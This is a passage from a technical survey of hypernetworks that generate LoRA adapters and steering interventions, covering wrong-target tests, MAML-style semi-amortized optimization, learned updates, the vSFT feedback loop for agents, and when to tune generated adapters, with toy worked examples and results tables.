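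Latent Merger has the highest score in every column, including the one for ten documents, twice as many as it handled in training. Even so, with five documents, Doc-to-LoRA's score falls by more than half from 66.8, and *SHINE*'s falls by about 30% from 56.8. Part of this loss is probably unavoidable, because one rank-8 adapter has to store what five stored before.

Internalizer's hypernetwork generates the shared part as a separate block that is the same for every document, and adds it once so the chunks don't each have to repeat it. Internalizer still failed beyond eight chunks, so repetition of the shared part can't be the only obstacle to adding up many updates.

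### Whether the target's content matters

If generated interventions have so much in common, a good score on held-out targets may not mean that the network has generalized. It could output nearly the same useful intervention for every target. Or it could have memorized the interventions for its training targets and, for each new target, output the one for the most similar training target.

Li and Chen (2026), in *SKILL2STEER*, found a clear case of a network that succeeds with hardly any regard to the target. Their hypernetwork reads a written skill for an AI agent and outputs a low-rank change to the activations after each layer of Qwen3-8B. They tested it on questions that the agent answers with the help of a search engine. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers to questions that need only one fact:

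| Change to the model | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| From the correct skill | 46.6 |
| From a different skill in the same field | 46.3 |
| From a skill in another field | 47.9 |
| Average over several skills | 47.1 |
| Random direction of the same size | 37.3 and 40.2 (two runs) |
| None | 40.5 |

The change has to come from the trained network, but which skill the network reads makes no difference. The change mainly makes the agent search first and answer briefly, and average output per step fell from 2,238 characters to 45. Li and Chen also found that a LoRA adapter made from the wrong skill worked as well as one made from the right skill. The test may be unusually easy to pass, since searching and then answering briefly suits all these questions. Skills that call for conflicting behaviour would be a harder test.

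Repeating the test with a deliberately wrong target is an easy way to detect this, and other systems pass it. Text-to-LoRA's scores fell when it received descriptions of the wrong task. Cheng and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA texts about subjects such as bonsai, then asked the model 30 questions about facts that other documents contradicted. It gave the contradicting document's answer once. The 96.7% on invented facts is even stronger evidence, because neither the base model nor any training document could have supplied those answers.

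That result also rules out pure memorization for documents. Memorization is harder to rule out for concepts, because an intervention for a similar style might score well on a new one. HyperTransport's distance test provides some indirect evidence. A network that only returned the nearest training concept's intervention should do worse as that concept gets further away. This happened to some extent on Nitro-1-PixArt but not on DMD2. A more direct test would replace each generated intervention with the one for the nearest training concept. If the scores stayed the same, the network would be doing little more than looking up the closest match.

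## Combining a prediction with further optimization

A generated intervention can serve as the starting point for gradient descent, which may then need fewer steps than optimizing from scratch. Amos calls a method semi-amortized if it still uses the target's loss to produce a solution, and fully amortized if it only runs a network. A semi-amortized method can learn beforehand one starting point for all targets, a starting point for each target, or the rule that updates the solution at each step.

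### What a better start saves

In the straight-line example, the best solution for target 3 is 9, and the line predicts 5.67. With the loss (θ − 9)² and a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.8. To shrink an initial error e₀ to ε takes

n = ln(e₀/ε) / ln(1/0.8)

steps, rounded up. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes 21 steps from 0 and 16 steps from 5.67. The prediction removes 63% of the initial error but saves only 24% of the steps, because the saving grows with the logarithm of the initial error. Even a prediction ten times closer to the answer would save only about ten more steps. Higher accuracy makes the relative saving smaller still: reaching an error of 0.001 takes 41 steps from 0 and 37 from the prediction.

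A good start helps much more when only a few steps are possible. After three steps, the loss is 21.2 when starting from 0 and 2.9 when starting from 5.67. A good start also helps when the loss has several minima. If there were a worse minimum at 2, separated from the one at 9 by a ridge at 5, gradient descent from 0 would stop at 2 however long it ran, while descent from 5.67 would still reach 9.

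Improving the update can save more steps than improving the starting point. A step size of 0.25 halves the error at each step, so 7 steps from 0 are enough. A step size of 0.5 reaches 9 in one step.

For LoRA adapters, distance to the solution is a less reliable guide to how good a starting point is. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), theory suggests that a good start should already contain the main input and output directions of the best weight update. An adapter with A = 0 and B = 0 contains none of them. It also never changes during training, because the gradient for each factor is a product that contains the other factor, so both gradients are zero. Regression on ambiguous LoRA factors can push a hypernetwork's outputs towards zero, which would make them bad starting points as well as bad adapters.

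### One starting point for all targets

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns a single starting point θ₀ from which a few gradient steps work well for any target. It has two loops. With one gradient step, as in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026), they are:

inner loop: θ_c = θ₀ − α ∇L_train(θ₀; c)

outer loop: θ₀ ← θ₀ − β ∇_θ₀ L_test(θ_c; c)

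The inner loop adapts to one target c. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted θ_c on new data for the same target and changes the starting point to reduce it. Since θ_c depends on θ₀, the outer gradient has to pass through the inner step:

∇_θ₀ L_test(θ_c; c) = (I − αH) ∇L_test(θ_c; c)

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss at θ₀. With K inner steps there are K such factors. For an adapter of 3.4 million numbers, H would have over 11 trillion entries, so implementations compute only its product with a vector. This still adds a lot of computation, and a first-order version of MAML simply leaves H out. Amos reports that this shortcut works well in some cases.

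To see what H contributes, suppose two targets have the losses θ² and 4(θ − 4)², and the step size is 0.1. One step removes 20% of the error on the first target and 80% on the second.

| How the start is chosen | Start | Average loss after one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average loss before the step | 3.2 | 3.33 |
| First-order MAML | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| Full MAML | 0.8 | 1.02 |

Full MAML's starting point is close to the first target's solution because the gradient step can fix most of the error on the second target. So the intervention that works best without tuning may not be the best starting point for tuning.

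*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) applies this idea to documents. The inner loop takes one gradient step on a text, and the outer loop trains the model to answer questions about the text after that step. In one variant, both loops update the same LoRA adapter, to test whether any adapter is a good starting point for later fine-tuning. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) also learns a shared adapter, and penalizes each task's adapter during training for moving too far from the shared one. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) learns the starting weights for a language model that keeps training on the text it reads.

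A starting point shared by all targets contains no information about any particular target, so the gradient steps have to supply everything specific to it. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) replaces MAML's inner gradient steps with one learned step computed from a written instruction. On BabyAI, a set of simulated tasks with written instructions, this matched or beat the baselines and took much less time per training iteration. The method is close to a hypernetwork because it combines shared weights with a change predicted from text.

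### A starting point for each target

In variational inference, each observation x needs its own parameters λ. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, predicted λ with an encoder and then refined it:

1. The encoder outputs a starting point λ₀ for x.
2. K steps of gradient ascent improve it, giving λ_K.
3. Training updates the encoder to improve the objective at λ_K, not at λ₀.

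As in MAML, the training signal passes back through the gradient steps and picks up a factor with second derivatives at each one. Kim and colleagues approximate the product of H and a vector v by computing the gradient at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇f(λ + εv) − ∇f(λ)] / ε, with ε = 10⁻⁵

They also had to limit the size of the gradients. Otherwise, training came to rely on the refinement steps, and the encoder's predictions were poor.

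Their first experiment is the closest to interventions on a frozen model, because it kept the generative model fixed. The score is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, in nats, so lower is better. It was 21.77 with the encoder alone, 22.33 after 20 optimization steps from a random start, and 20.13 when optimization started from the encoder's prediction. The true negative log-likelihood was about 19.63, so refinement closed about three quarters of the gap between the encoder's score and the true value.

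In the other experiments, Kim and colleagues trained the generative model as well. They compared their method with a simpler one that trains the encoder on its unrefined prediction and adds the gradient steps afterwards:

| Method | Steps | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder alone | 0 | 330.2 | 90.43 |
| Random start | 20 | 330.8 | 90.51 |
| Random start | 40 | 329.8 | 90.44 |
| Random start | 80 | – | 90.27 |
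| Encoder trained without the steps, then refined | 20 | 330.5 | 90.19 |
| Encoder trained through the steps | 10 | 327.6 | 90.20 |
| Encoder trained through the steps | 20 | 327.5 | 90.05 |

On text, refinement helped only when the encoder was trained by backpropagating through the refinement steps. On images, refinement worked nearly as well without this training. There, ten steps from a predicted starting point did slightly better than 80 steps from a random one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because each method also produced a different generative model.

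Taking more refinement steps at test time than in training brought no further improvement. Each training step requires several backward passes through the generative model. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) notes that refinement also adds computation for every new observation.

HyperDreamBooth uses the simpler method, training its hypernetwork without passing gradients through the later tuning. For a new face, the hypernetwork predicts a rank-1 adapter. HyperDreamBooth then raises the adapter's rank, so the final adapter isn't limited to the small family that the hypernetwork can output, and tunes it on the photo with about 20 seconds of ordinary fine-tuning.

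The prediction alone did as well on a face recognition measure as a full DreamBooth optimization. Tuning the prediction improved the result modestly and took a fifteenth of DreamBooth's time.

### Learning the update

Marino and colleagues went further and replaced gradient ascent with a trained network:

λ_{t+1} = f(∇L_t, λ_t; φ)

The network f takes the current estimate and its gradient, and outputs the next estimate. Ordinary gradient ascent is the special case where f adds a fixed multiple of the gradient to the current estimate. A learned rule can instead take large steps where that is safe and small ones near the optimum.

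Another version gives the network the errors behind the gradient instead of the gradient itself. These are the differences between the observation and its reconstruction, and between the current estimate and what the model expects before seeing the observation. This worked better than using the gradient when only a few steps were possible. If every observation starts from the same λ₀, the first reconstruction error is a shifted and rescaled copy of the observation, so an ordinary encoder is a learned update that stops after one step.

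On images of handwritten digits, the learned updates converged faster than conventional optimizers and reached better estimates on average. They remained stable for hundreds of steps, although training had used only 16. Compared with standard encoders, they lowered the negative log-likelihood on digits from 84.14 to 83.84, and perplexity on news articles from 323 to 285. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.)

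MEND edits facts with a one-step learned update that turns a fine-tuning gradient into a better weight change. Like Marino and colleagues' method, it needs a loss and a backward pass for every new target.

### Updates from written feedback

*vSFT*, which Wen, Chen and colleagues released in November 2026, uses written feedback instead of gradients. It gives an AI agent up to ten attempts at a task:

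1. A hypernetwork turns the agent's general instructions, some worked examples and any feedback so far into a rank-8 LoRA adapter.
2. The agent attempts the task with this adapter, seeing only the task itself and its own actions and observations.
3. If it fails, a supervisor reads the record of the attempt. The supervisor, which can be the same language model, writes down what went wrong and a skill that might help with similar tasks.
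4. The hypernetwork produces a new adapter from the extended feedback, and this replaces the old one.

The feedback plays the role that the gradient plays in a learned update, but the hypernetwork doesn't receive the current adapter as input. It predicts each adapter from scratch, using a longer description, so the weight changes don't accumulate. Text accumulates in the description, but the method keeps only the most recent entries.

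The hypernetwork has Doc-to-LoRA's architecture and starts from its trained weights. Without further training, it produced agents that almost never succeeded. Wen and colleagues therefore collected successful attempts by agents that had the instructions and feedback in their prompts. They trained the hypernetwork so that the adapted agent would take the same actions without the instructions or feedback in its prompt.

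They tested it on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with Qwen3-4B as both agent and supervisor. Reflexion also allows ten attempts, but puts the feedback in the prompt. GRPO and GiGPO train the agent with reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback, one attempt | 57.2 | 18.8 |
| vSFT, one attempt | 64.7 | 24.5 |
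| Reflexion | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| GRPO | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| GiGPO | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| vSFT | 92.7 | 49.0 |
| vSFT, stronger supervisor | 96.7 | 59.8 |

vSFT solved about four fifths of the ALFWorld tasks that remained unsolved after the first attempt. Part of its lead over Reflexion may come from training on successful attempts, since Reflexion reached 83.1% on ALFWorld when its agent had first received supervised fine-tuning.

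The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because the loop stops at the first success, so extra attempts can only help. When Wen and colleagues gave a GiGPO-trained agent nine attempts per task without feedback, it solved 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks. Adding vSFT, with a similar number of attempts, raised this to 88.7%. Most of the 17-point lead over GiGPO in the table therefore seems to come from retries.

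Generating and loading the adapters took about a tenth of the running time, and vSFT took 3% longer than Reflexion in total. Collecting the data and training the hypernetwork took 54 hours on one GPU, compared with 623 hours for GRPO. However, the method needs an environment that provides a signal of whether an attempt succeeded. A user who wants a steering vector or a stored document often has no such signal.

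### Tuning a generated adapter

*HyperTuning* (Phang et al., 2022) reported that fine-tuning gave better results when it started from parameters generated by a hypernetwork. Recent work on storing documents has mostly treated generation and optimization as alternatives, so there is little direct evidence on how many tuning steps a generated adapter needs or whether tuning closes the amortization gap.

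Charakorn and colleagues' results suggest that the data used to tune a generated adapter would matter more than the number of steps. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA's adapters clearly beat adapters optimized from scratch on 20 generated questions. Tuning a Doc-to-LoRA adapter on the same 20 questions for long enough could therefore overfit it to those questions and make it worse on others.

The earlier example can illustrate this. Suppose the best solution is still 9, but the tuning data are limited, so the loss has its minimum at 9 plus a random error with variance v. If r = 0.8ⁿ is the fraction of the initial error left after n steps, the expected squared error is

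v(1 − r)² + e₀²r²

The first term is what tuning picks up from the noise, and the second is what remains of the initial error.

| Steps | Poor data (v = 25), from 0 | Poor data, from 5.67 | Good data (v = 1), from 5.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 1.0 |

With poor data, two tuning steps improve the prediction, but five leave it worse than it was before tuning. After 20 steps, starting from the prediction no longer makes a difference. With better data, it is safe to tune for longer. A user would need some held-out questions to know when to stop.

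*SHINE* provides further evidence that the data are decisive. It compares its generated adapters with methods that train one model on 200 SQuAD passages together at test time. Those methods scored 36.0 when trained on the passages alone and 59.4 when GPT-4.1's additional text about the passages was included. SHINE's adapters scored 63.6 without test-time training, but each adapter had to store only its own passage.

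Other experiments start fine-tuning from adapters that don't come from a hypernetwork. *ConsNoTrainLoRA* (2025) calculates a starting adapter from a few training examples and then fine-tunes it. On Stable Diffusion, its best variant scored 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than RS-LoRA, a common version of LoRA, on three quality measures. The adapters also changed less during training than they did from several other starting points, which suggests that they began closer to their final state. But LoRA-GA, another method that calculates its starting adapter from data, did worse than ordinary LoRA on all three measures, so using data to choose the start doesn't always help. *GRAFT* (2026) instead retrieves an existing adapter made for a different model. A fixed matrix translates the new model's activations into a form the old adapter can use, and fine-tuning continues from there.

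Generated adapters may behave differently from both of these. Yang and colleagues found that most of a generated adapter's effect lies in a few directions, while a fine-tuned adapter's effect is more spread out. A generated adapter can therefore have a low loss and still be far from the solution separate optimization would find. Tuning would then probably lead to a different solution near the generated adapter, and the distance to the separately fitted adapter would be a poor predictor of the number of steps.

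Tuning could also happen inside the hypernetwork. Amos describes methods that take gradient steps on a network's internal variables instead of on the solution itself. For a generated adapter, this would mean adjusting the latents and letting the final layers turn them into weights. The result would still be the kind of adapter the hypernetwork can produce. This should reduce overfitting, but it also limits how much of the gap tuning can close.

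It is also possible to spend more computation on a prediction without any gradients. Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, trained a hypernetwork that reads a question and outputs a probability distribution over LoRA adapters. In the simplest version, each adapter is

μ(x) + σ(x) ⊙ ε

where x is the question, μ and σ are the hypernetwork's outputs, and ε is random noise. The method draws several adapters, answers the question with each one, and can choose the final answer by majority vote. Accuracy rose with the number of adapters, and the approach often beat drawing the same number of answers from a single model. It needs no training data for the new question, so it avoids overfitting at this stage. But it can only choose among answers from adapters that the hypernetwork already considers plausible, whereas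 gradient descent can correct an error that all of them share.
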